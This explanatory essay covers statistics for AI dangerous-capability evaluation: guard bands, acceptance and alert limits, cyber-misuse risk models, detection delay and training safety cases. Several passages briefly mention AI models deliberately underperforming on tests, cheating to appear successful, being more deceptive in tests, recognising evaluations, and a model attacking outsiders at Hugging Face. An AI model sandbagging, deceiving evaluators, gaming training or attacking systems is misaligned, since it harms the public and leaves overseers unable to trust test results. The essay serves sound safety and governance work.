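The drop from 41% to 33% has two causes. OIML's rules assume that the inspector has already corrected for known systematic errors, so the developer must first add 6 points to the score. The larger uncertainty also widens the guard band to 10.7 points. The corrected estimate can be at most 39.3%, which corresponds to a measured score of 33.3%. The model solved 84 of the 200 tasks, and this limit allows at most 66.

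The corrected estimate of 48% is only 0.31 standard uncertainties below the threshold, which leaves a 38% chance that the model is over it. Failing therefore doesn't mean that the model is over the threshold, since it is still more likely to be below. To be 95% sure that the model had crossed the threshold, the developer would need a measured score of about 55%. A measured score between 33% and 55% doesn't establish, at that level of confidence, which side of the threshold the model is on.

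Earlier knowledge can change the 38% chance considerably. Suppose trends from smaller models had led the developer to expect an ability of 60%, with a standard uncertainty of 10 points. Combining this expectation with the test result by Bayes' theorem would raise the chance to about 61%. An expectation of 40% would instead lower it to about 21%. A developer using such expectations should write them down before the test, because afterwards it could easily choose one that gives the answer it wants.

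All of these figures assume that the model made a real effort.

A comparison with no stated uncertainty can look more convincing than it is. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe an organisation that accepts a new AI system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The scenario gives no uncertainty for the score. Under the 5% rule, the gap of 0.07 is wide enough only if the standard uncertainty is at most

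0.07 / 1.645 = 0.043

A standard uncertainty above 0.043 would reverse the verdict. At 0.10, for example, the system would have a 24% chance of being over the threshold. The scenario is only an illustration, and Lee and colleagues ask for confidence intervals elsewhere in the same paper. Still, 0.043 is less than a quarter of the score, and a score that combines test results with field data could easily have a larger uncertainty.

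### The cost of each mistake

The 5% is a convention, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer it to 1% or 10%. OIML calls the choice of acceptance limits a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) takes a similar view of the accuracy requirement in the European Union's AI Act. Whoever sets the acceptance threshold decides how much harm is tolerable, which is partly a question of values.

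Decision theory offers a way to derive the figure from the costs. Let p be the chance that the system is over the threshold, C_harm the cost of a false clearance and C_stop the cost of a needless stop. Proceeding has an expected cost of p × C_harm, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_stop. Proceeding is the better choice if

p < C_stop / (C_stop + C_harm)

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, give essentially the same rule for approving production processes and interpret guard bands as approximations to it. C_harm is the average cost of proceeding with a system that is over the threshold, including the cases in which nothing goes wrong. Both costs are specific to one decision, such as whether to train for another week before the next test.

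The argument for different limits at different stages has four premises:

1. A developer should proceed only if the expected cost of proceeding is lower than the expected cost of stopping.
2. A false clearance is more costly, compared with a needless stop, when a system is less contained and the decision is harder to reverse.
3. Containment and reversibility change between the stages of a system's life.
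4. A model does not become less likely to be over the threshold just because it has moved to a later stage.

A result can therefore be good enough for one stage and not for the next. The threshold stays the same because it marks the same capability throughout, but the acceptable chance of being wrong about that capability changes.

The premise about expected costs is the easiest to dispute. Someone who believes that a company has no right to weigh even an unlikely catastrophe against its own lost revenue could replace the cost rule with a fixed cap on the probability of catastrophe. The limits would still differ by stage, because a dangerous model is less likely to cause a catastrophe in an isolated environment than when the public can use it.

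The premises about containment and reversibility are factual claims, and they mostly hold. But the break-in at Hugging Face showed that a mistake can be damaging even before release.

The last premise is hard to deny. If anything, the chance rises after release, because more people look for ways to bring out the model's abilities.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented ratios, suppose a false clearance does 10 times as much harm as a needless stop during contained training, and 1,000 times as much in an irreversible release.

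| Decision | Cost ratio | Highest acceptable chance of being over the threshold | Multiplier | Acceptance limit for the measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue contained training | 10 | 1/11, or 9% | 1.34 | 35% |
| Release irreversibly | 1,000 | 1/1,001, or 0.1% | 3.09 | 24% |

At 42%, the model fails both. With a 38% chance of being over the threshold, it would pass only if a false clearance were no more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a needless stop. The developer can improve the test or take the action the threshold calls for, such as tighter security, rather than abandon the training run. If taking that action needlessly would do little harm, C_stop is small and the rule recommends it at an even lower probability.

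The release limit is much less reliable than the training limit because it depends on the far end of the normal distribution. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the elicitation gap is 40 points instead of about 6. A model that scored 20% would then have roughly a 1% chance of being over the threshold, ten times the acceptable level, even though its score is below the calculated limit of 24%. Few developers can be 99.9% sure that the gap is not that large. A capability score is therefore unlikely to be enough to justify an irreversible release without other evidence.

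### Would a single limit be harder to game?

A single limit for all stages is attractive because anyone can check it and a developer can't call a public release a "limited preview" to qualify for a more lenient one. If limits differed by stage, the developer might also treat the lenient training limit as a precedent when it wants to release.

But a single limit has to be wrong for at least one stage. If the invented developer used the training limit of 35% at every stage, it could release a model with a 9% chance of being over the threshold, about 90 times the chance the release rule allows. If it used 24% at every stage, it would keep interrupting training over models that are probably harmless.

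Fixing the rule in advance provides most of the protection against gaming. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that evaluators agree on capability thresholds while designing the test, and the same advice applies to a schedule of limits. A developer that publishes its threshold, its method of calculating uncertainty and the acceptable chance of error for each stage has little more freedom to game the result than it would with a single limit. It can still argue about which stage a decision belongs to, so the schedule should define stages by who has access and what the developer can undo, rather than by what the developer calls the release.

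### What if nobody knows the costs?

Nobody can reliably quantify the harm of a catastrophe, and the ratios of 10 and 1,000 could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the exact limits but a weaker reason to avoid the method, because every acceptance limit implies a ratio, whether or not anyone states it. A 5% limit implies that a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a needless stop. Comparing the best estimate directly with the threshold implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, which hardly anyone would defend for a dangerous capability.

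The limits also change fairly little with the ratio. In the invented example, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 lowers the acceptance limit by 6.5 points, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by another 5, so a tenfold error in the ratio matters about as much as leaving out the 6-point elicitation correction. Some verdicts, such as the one for the model at 42%, don't depend on the exact ratio.

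Who estimates the costs matters more. Because much of C_harm falls on outsiders, a regulator or another outside body should set the ratio, or at least review it.

### Do guard bands reward poor measurement?

If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, and calculates the guard band honestly, better measurement makes it easier to pass because the band can be narrower. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, makes this point when it calls for better metrology to reduce "the need for large safety margins".

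Developers have no incentive to measure carefully if they must all use the same wide guard band. If a regulator has to prove that a model is over the threshold, developers even benefit from measuring less carefully. With a standard uncertainty of 6.5 points, the invented model would have to score 55% before the regulator could be 95% sure. With a worse test that had an uncertainty of 10 points, the model could score up to 60% before the regulator could be that sure.

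A developer that calculates its own uncertainty has a different temptation, to leave out some sources of it. The invented model passes, without any change to the model itself, if the developer treats related tasks as independent and ignores elicitation. The developer could easily defend each omission as a simplification. This is the most serious of the objections, because the developer could follow the rule exactly and still choose whether the model passes.

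Outsiders could limit this freedom by deciding in advance which sources of uncertainty a developer has to include. They could also refuse imprecise results. Under one rule that OIML describes for verifying measuring instruments, twice the standard uncertainty may be no more than a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed. A regulator could set a maximum uncertainty for AI tests too. Some developers would then understate their uncertainty, so a maximum would work only if someone else checked the calculation.

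### Guard bands in AI research

Explicit guard bands seem to be rare in AI evaluation. One of the few examples is in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026). Its models are far from frontier AI and use a smartphone's magnetic sensor to locate a person in an underground mine.

Almost three years after training, only 42 of the 95 original location classes were still accessible. A model that guessed at random would therefore choose an inaccessible class 55.8% of the time. Platte and colleagues set the ceiling for such errors at 27.9%, half the chance level, and base its guard band on JCGM 106. They acknowledge that their other criterion has no guard band.

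Their results also show why a developer shouldn't judge a system by its average. They trained each configuration many times and based the decision to deploy on the 5% quantile, the level that all but the worst 5% of the trained models reach. One configuration easily passed a test based on its average, but its 5% quantile was less than a tenth of what random guessing would achieve.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) controls the chance of error without a guard band. An AI model judges whether answers are correct, and the researchers use examples marked by humans to set a limit on the judge's uncertainty that keeps the probability of a wrong verdict below a level the user has chosen. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web for more evidence, and if that doesn't help, it gives no verdict and flags the case for a human. A developer with a model between 33% and 55% could similarly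 gather better evidence, then pass the decision to someone else if the result is still unclear.

The European code of practice calls for a safety margin, but a developer can choose one without calculating an uncertainty. A margin of 5 points, which would sound cautious, would put the acceptance limit for the invented model at 45%, and the model would pass.

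## From a test score to an estimate of risk

A guard band makes it less likely that a model over the threshold will pass, but it can't correct a misplaced threshold. The hypothetical developer chose 50% of tasks solved, and nothing so far justifies that number. The right number depends partly on how many people want to misuse the model and how good their targets' defences are, neither of which the score measures. To justify its threshold, the developer needs a risk model, an explicit account of how a capability leads to harm, with a number for each step.

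According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), no existing cybersecurity benchmark links particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model helping a professional hacker compromise critical national infrastructure. Murray, Quarks and colleagues argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) that a company that measures only capability can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient.

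### The expected-harm model

Anterola and colleagues use a simple risk model to compare the thresholds of different companies. They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware attacks on large companies, and calculate for each one

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI, add up the differences, and adjust for how openly the developer releases the model:

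additional harm = release multiplier × sum over pathways of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

The multiplier is 1 for a public API. It is higher for published weights, which anyone can copy and strip of their safety layers, and lower if the developer restricts access.

For ransomware against large companies, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. A model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts. With a 60% chance of success and $4 million of harm per success, the extra attempts would cause $12 billion of harm a year.

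This calculation applies the 60% chance of success only to the extra attempts and keeps the existing 50,000 at 50%, the assumed chance without AI. If AI also raised the chance for those 50,000 to 60%, that alone would add $20 billion, so the estimate depends heavily on whether AI helps established criminals too.

An attack usually has several steps that must all succeed, so its overall chance of success is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Small improvements across steps can therefore add up. Raising the chance from 70% to 80% at each of six steps more than doubles the overall chance, from 12% to 26%. But if a single step already succeeds 90% of the time, making it certain to succeed would raise the overall chance by only a ninth.

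### Carrying uncertainty through the model

Multiplying the best guesses gives a single number but doesn't show how wrong it might be. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws one value at random from each, calculates the harm, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results form a 90% interval.

Suppose the hypothetical developer makes the following estimates for one pathway.

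| Input | Best guess | Uncertainty factor | Share of the variance, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional attempts per year | 200 | 2 | 26% |
| Chance of success, informed by the test | 5% | 1.5 | 9% |
| Harm per success | $10 million | 3 | 65% |
| Additional harm per year | $100 million | 3.9 | 100% |

An uncertainty factor of 2 is one standard deviation on a log scale. It means that the developer is about two-thirds confident that the true number lies between half and double its best guess. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow normal distributions, the developer doesn't need a simulation. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms, so the variances of the logarithms add too:

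ln(combined factor) = √((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.36

The combined factor is e<sup>1.36</sup>, or 3.9. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations, or a factor of about 9.4, in each direction, so it runs from $11 million to $940 million. A simulation is useful when the developer adds several pathways together or chooses distributions of other shapes.

Adding more test tasks would hardly narrow this interval, because the test provides evidence only about the chance of success. Even if the developer knew that chance exactly, the interval would shrink only from a factor of 9.4 to a factor of 8.5 in each direction. Better data on the harm from past attacks would help more. If the data reduced the uncertainty factor for harm from 3 to 2, the interval would shrink to a factor of 5.7 in each direction.

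The test is more useful when the developer compares two versions of a model. Both versions would face much the same attackers and victims, so most of the uncertainty about attempts and harm cancels out in the ratio of their risks. The test can therefore help the developer judge whether an update has increased the risk, even if it provides little information about the absolute risk.

The $100 million is the median harm. The expected harm is the average, which is about 2.5 times higher, at $250 million, because the distribution has a long upper tail. A developer that multiplies its best guesses and calls the result "expected harm" therefore underestimates it. The true figure also has about a 4.5% chance of being above $1 billion, which would be just acceptable under a 5% rule but not under a 1% rule.

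### What correlated inputs do

The inputs are probably not independent. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that more people are likely to attempt an attack if it has a better chance of success. On a log scale, each correlated pair of inputs adds this much to the variance:

2 × correlation × ln(first factor) × ln(second factor)

With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the hypothetical developer's interval widens from a factor of 9.4 on each side of the median to a factor of 20. The median stays at $100 million, but the average rises to $530 million and the chance of exceeding $1 billion rises from 4.5% to 10%. The model would now fail the 5% rule, although none of the best guesses has changed.

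A negative correlation narrows the interval. For example, criminals who choose large, well-defended victims may make fewer attempts but do more harm each time they succeed. If attempts and harm had a correlation of −0.5 and the chance of success were independent of both, the interval would extend by a factor of 5.6 in each direction.

Errors can also be correlated across pathways. An overestimate for one pathway partly cancels an underestimate for another in the total, but the estimates for all pathways are probably too low if evaluators failed to bring out the model's full ability or the model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect the possibility of such underperformance to outweigh any other input once a risk model includes it, but their own models leave it out and assume that the test results are accurate.

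The simulation accounts for some of the correlation between opinions by drawing all the inputs in each round from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything stays pessimistic throughout the calculation. But it doesn't model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success.

### How experts turn scores into inputs

Little data connects benchmark scores to real attacks, so Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues asked experts to estimate the link. Their cyber study covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI, using incident data and case studies. They then paired each input that AI might affect with a benchmark, either Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.

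They ranked the tasks on each benchmark by difficulty and selected five. For each of the five, they asked the experts to estimate the input, supposing that this was the hardest task an AI model could solve more than nine times out of ten. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to such a model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed and revised their answers.

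Nine experts completed this process for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each made 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates in the role of five invented experts. The model also assessed the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. This suggests that the results for the other eight scenarios may be too low, although the human experts could also be wrong.

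The simulations gave wider distributions as the assumed AI ability rose. Four inputs (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success) contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so the 9% in the invented example does not hold generally. But even with four equal shares, knowing the chance of success exactly would narrow the interval only from a factor of 9.4 in each direction to a factor of about seven. In Murray and colleagues' models, the benchmark also informs the other inputs, which makes the test more important. However, the spread comes from the experts' uncertainty about what a given score implies, which adding tasks to the benchmark would not remove.

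### A calibration for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public API access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of additional harm a year. Two of the inputs are based on data. The first is the total harm from cybercrime without AI, which Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They combined surveys of victims in the United Kingdom and the United States with figures on security spending.

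The second is a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six out of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 26% to 88%. Anterola and colleagues use 60% as the success rate for attacks on real companies, which is a large extrapolation. When they instead multiply the success probabilities for individual steps from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, they get 8.4%. They report this sevenfold difference as an open question.

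Most of the other inputs are their own assumptions. They divided the $500 billion among ten pathways, choosing the numbers so that they would add up to the total. They also assumed the number of attempts AI would add, most of the success rates and all the release multipliers.

The network test has little effect on the estimate. If the model had never completed the attack, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, because 73% of the harm comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing that don't require this ability. Anterola and colleagues compare the total with $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The estimated harm from public access would far exceed that amount whatever the test result. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and their total consists mostly of many small ones.

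The estimate is too high because it leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders. Even if defensive AI prevented all the additional harm from the less sophisticated pathways, about $18 billion would remain.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Additional harm per year | Range if harm without AI is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
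| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| API for trusted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

For trusted customers, the multiplier is lowest for amateurs, who rarely get through identity checks, and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate users. The ranges in the last column reflect only uncertainty about existing cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues have not yet run a Monte Carlo simulation.

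The estimate for trusted access appears to stay below $1 billion throughout, but multipliers just over three times as high would raise the central estimate above $1 billion. If this estimate were as uncertain as the one in the invented example, there would be a 20% chance that the true value is above $1 billion. The near-zero multiplier for internal use accounts for insiders and theft, but not for models that attack outsiders on their own, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face.

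The multipliers are more useful as targets. To bring the estimate below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. An auditor could then measure how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often users get around the monitoring and how well the company protects the weights. Such a target is a clearer requirement than "trusted access", a label that a company could apply to almost any restriction.

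Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on how often a model completes the whole simulated attack, rather than on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once this rate, measured with a fixed computing budget, is distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of an exact binomial interval to be above zero. But this is true after any success at all, so one lucky attempt would still be enough. Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would cross it 40% of the time in a test with 10 attempts and 92% of the time in one with 50.

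### Why there is no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues apply the same model to biological weapons but decline to propose a threshold. They can check at least some of the inputs for cyberattacks against real incidents. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has measured the chance of completing the whole process, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these inputs, but there is no record of outcomes to test their estimates against.

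The available tests are also inadequate, because no single one covers the whole process, has been independently validated and is still hard enough to separate the best models. Many measure knowledge, where some scores are already close to the maximum, but the main obstacles are still practical laboratory skills and access to materials. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, so better knowledge adds little if a practical step is still very unlikely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues warn that laboratory automation and specialised design tools are weakening these practical obstacles, so the overall chance may not stay low.

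Anthropic's series of trials in which people work with a model's help comes closest to a full test. Help from Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the results have no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise.

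Anterola and colleagues describe a future threshold for which experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The threshold would apply if the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in the chance of success exceeded a limit such as 2. A 10% chance of exceeding the limit would therefore be enough for the threshold to apply, which has the same effect as a guard band.

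They don't attempt a risk model for AI that automates AI research, because it has no precedent. Instead, they set the threshold at progress five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times that trend.

### Do these models give false precision?

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks far more exact than it is, and the modellers' own results support the complaint that such numbers are largely invented. In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those for the risk without AI. This removed part of the upper tail and lowered the average. One human expert gave an estimate three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value. Murray and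 colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

But readers can find these faults only because the researchers wrote their numbers down. A company that says its model "significantly" increases risk gives a critic much less to check. Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice false numbers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, and he objected to all three. One reviewer is weak evidence, but they could not have run the test on a purely verbal assessment.

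Written estimates can also turn out to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, the researchers have to revise the model. One of SaferAI's ransomware scenarios predicts a substantial rise in attacks per attacker once AI can solve all of BountyBench. But such a rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because AI models and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

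The method's handling of rare catastrophes is a more serious weakness than its false precision. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the average of each input, and people find it hard to include extreme events in an average. Murray and colleagues think the method probably underestimates the total risk where such events dominate, and they recommend modelling those events separately.

The complaint about false precision is therefore strongest for biological weapons, where nobody can check the estimates, and for close results such as the one for trusted access. It is weaker when a conclusion would hold despite large errors in every input, or when the developer only wants to know which input to study next. For the invented developer, the risk model can show whether a 50% threshold is far too high or too low, but it can't justify choosing 50% over 45%. If the chance of a successful attack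 rose in proportion to the score, that difference would change the estimated harm by 10%, while the estimate is uncertain by a factor of nine in each direction.

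## Limits during training

With an acceptance limit of 33%, the hypothetical developer can judge whether a model is safely below the threshold on the day of the test. A model in training may be more capable a week later, and the developer won't know by how much until it tests again.

Checkpoints are also hard to test because an unfinished model may not yet follow instructions or use software tools reliably, so a test may draw out less of its ability. If the developer estimated the elicitation gap for a checkpoint at 9 points instead of 6, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points instead of 4, the acceptance limit would fall from 33% to 29%.

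The model may also do harm before anyone considers releasing it. During reinforcement learning, it often has tools and a place to run code, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* warns that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. A model could therefore learn how to break into computers before that training is complete.

### The alert limit

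An alert limit is a lower level that triggers closer testing or preparation before the model reaches the threshold. To set one, the developer subtracts the growth it expects before it can respond:

alert limit = acceptance limit − monthly growth × (months between tests + months of preparation)

Suppose the score grows by 3 points a month, and the developer tests monthly and needs a month to prepare safeguards. In the worst case, the model passes the alert limit just after a test. The score then grows by 3 points before the next test and by another 3 while the developer prepares. The safeguards must be ready by the time the score reaches 33%, so the alert limit is 33 − 3 × (1 + 1) = 27%.

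| Time between tests | Preparation | Alert limit |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | One month | 28.5% |
| One month | One month | 27% |
| One month | Three months | 21% |
| Six months | One month | 12% |
| One month | Training stops until the safeguards are ready | 30% |

Each month needed to prepare safeguards lowers the alert limit as much as a month between tests, so a developer that prepares them early can set a higher limit. A developer that is willing to stop training until the safeguards are ready can also set a higher limit, because the model doesn't improve in the meantime.

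The hypothetical model has now reached 42%. If it improved steadily, it passed 27% five months earlier, which would have left enough time even for some slow security work.

### Why tests detect dangerous capabilities late

The alert limit allows for the time between tests, but a test can also miss an ability the model already has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how such misses lead to underestimation and delay.

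One framework places AI systems on a single scale of danger and orders tests by the level each can detect. At each level, the tests have a sensitivity r, the rate at which they detect an ability the system has. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels above the system's true level never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

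For the estimate to be no higher than a level x, every test between x and the true level y must miss. If the sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance of this is

P(estimate ≤ x) = e<sup>−r(y − x)</sup>

If it varies, the integral of the sensitivity from x to y replaces r(y − x). With constant sensitivity, the average underestimate is about 1/r. Setting x equal to the threshold gives the chance that the evaluator has noticed the crossing:

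chance of detection = 1 − e<sup>−r × distance past the threshold</sup>

The chance that the evaluator has noticed the crossing is zero at the moment it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensitivity is 0.3 per point of danger and the system gains 3 points a month. The estimate is then too low by 3.3 points on average. The chance of having noticed the crossing is 59% after a month and takes more than three months to reach 95%. Doubling the sensitivity would halve both the underestimate and the delay.

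The benefit of extra testing depends on which abilities the new tests cover. Only tests above the threshold can show that a system has crossed it. If no test covers the next 6 points, the chance of detection stays at zero for two months, however good the easier tests are. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting investment between tests near the estimated frontier, which track progress, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit the delay in detection.

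They identify two main reasons for poor detection. Evaluators don't know how capabilities will develop, so they may build the wrong tests. Competition between developers can also discourage investment in testing or stop them from acting on a good estimate.

Developers can offset some of this delay by acting before the estimate reaches the threshold. With a sensitivity of 0.3, a developer that acts when the estimate comes within 10 points of the threshold has a 95% chance of acting by the time the system itself reaches the threshold.

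Bova and colleagues' model does not include false alarms, although a real AI model can appear to succeed by cheating. They also expect the distribution of the estimate to be hard to measure accurately. Their work is therefore more useful for deciding where to add tests than for predicting how many months late a warning will be.

### Forecasting the next checkpoint

The growth of 3 points a month is itself an estimate. If the developer fits a straight line to its monthly scores, the uncertainty of a forecast is

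forecast uncertainty = s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the random error of each test, n is the number of tests, t is the date of the forecast, tᵢ are the test dates and t̄ is their average.

Suppose the random error is 2 points. The error from the choice of tasks is larger, but it mostly cancels out when the developer measures growth with the same tasks each month. A forecast for two months ahead has a standard uncertainty of 3.3 points after four tests and 7.2 points after two. Under the 5% rule, including this uncertainty would lower the alert limit from 27% to about 26% with four tests and to about 22% with two.

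These figures assume that growth follows a straight line. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the counterexample of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in training compute, so the article argues that a model's risk could also change over an increase of threefold or less. A line fitted to earlier checkpoints would not predict such a jump.

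Developers can also use smaller training runs to forecast how much compute would take a model over a threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, calls for making these forecasts with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate performance to training compute. A modest error in the predicted score can cause a large error in the compute estimate. If the score rises by 5 points each time compute doubles, a forecast that is 5 points too low would make the compute estimate twice the correct amount.

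OpenAI's recent experience suggests that errors in the dangerous direction do happen in practice. Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face incident showed the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities.

A capability trend is even less useful for predicting propensity, which can get worse from one version to the next. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could eventually help developers predict a change in propensity before the next test.

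### Triggers that companies have used

Some companies have tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic's earlier policy required a new full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* considers the OpenAI interval safer if the company can keep to it.

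If the invented model gained 5 points per doubling, its score would rise by 5 points between tests under the twofold rule and by 10 under the fourfold rule. An advantage of rules based on compute is that a company tests more often when it scales up faster. But improvements that need little compute, such as better supporting software, may not trigger a test, so a time limit is a useful addition. METR's template uses both, with a full evaluation after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

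Six months between evaluations is a long time if a model is improving quickly. In the invented example, that interval would put the alert limit at 12%, so the developer would also need cheaper tests in between.

When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company is supposed to plan a response. Bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve that response, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. An internal review is a proportionate first response to an early warning, but it protects nobody unless the plan includes a date or a score by which the safeguards must be ready.

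METR's template uses public benchmarks as the first trigger, much as Magic uses a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench. If a model reaches the chosen level on any benchmark, the company has to begin more thorough evaluations. METR leaves the levels blank but lists scores for comparison. On BioLP-Bench, a test of laboratory protocols, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. The company is supposed to choose a level significantly below such scores.

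For more advanced models, a company following the template also publishes two more numbers for each dangerous capability: a score below which it is confident that a model hasn't reached the threshold, and its best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. In the invented example, these are 33% and 50%. An alert limit of 27% would be a useful third number, because 33% is too late for the company to start preparing.

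The template partly makes up for this by limiting how long training can continue without an answer. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must halt frontier development. In the invented example, the score could rise by about 3 points during those four weeks.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case usually concerns a system intended for deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it in those terms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development. This is harder because the argument has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet.

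METR's template requires the developer to make a safety case before each increase in scale. The case must use test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour to show that the next round of training won't take the model over a dangerous-capability threshold without the necessary safeguards in place. A third party must approve the case, and training may go no further than the approved case allows.

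OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases a long-term goal because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, isolate the model from outside systems, and monitor it live. They should also keep records of the model's actions that nobody can alter. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

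In the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how OpenAI would decide whether a training run may proceed. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for gaps in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

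Individual vetoes reduce false clearances but increase false alarms. Suppose three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of objecting to a sound case, they block about 27% of sound runs. In practice the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so their errors are probably correlated, and all three probably miss a flaw more than 2.7% of the time.

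A safety case can also fail after approval. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, the guidelines call for a prepared plan to pause all affected runs. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This makes pausing the default, so training doesn't continue just because staff are asleep or disagree.

The guidelines also recommend that developers track whether models recognise tests, and set a level of this evaluation awareness above which a training run cannot proceed. A threshold based only on how often a model mentions being tested would be inadequate, because the purpose the model attributes to the test matters more. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps between tests and real use in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

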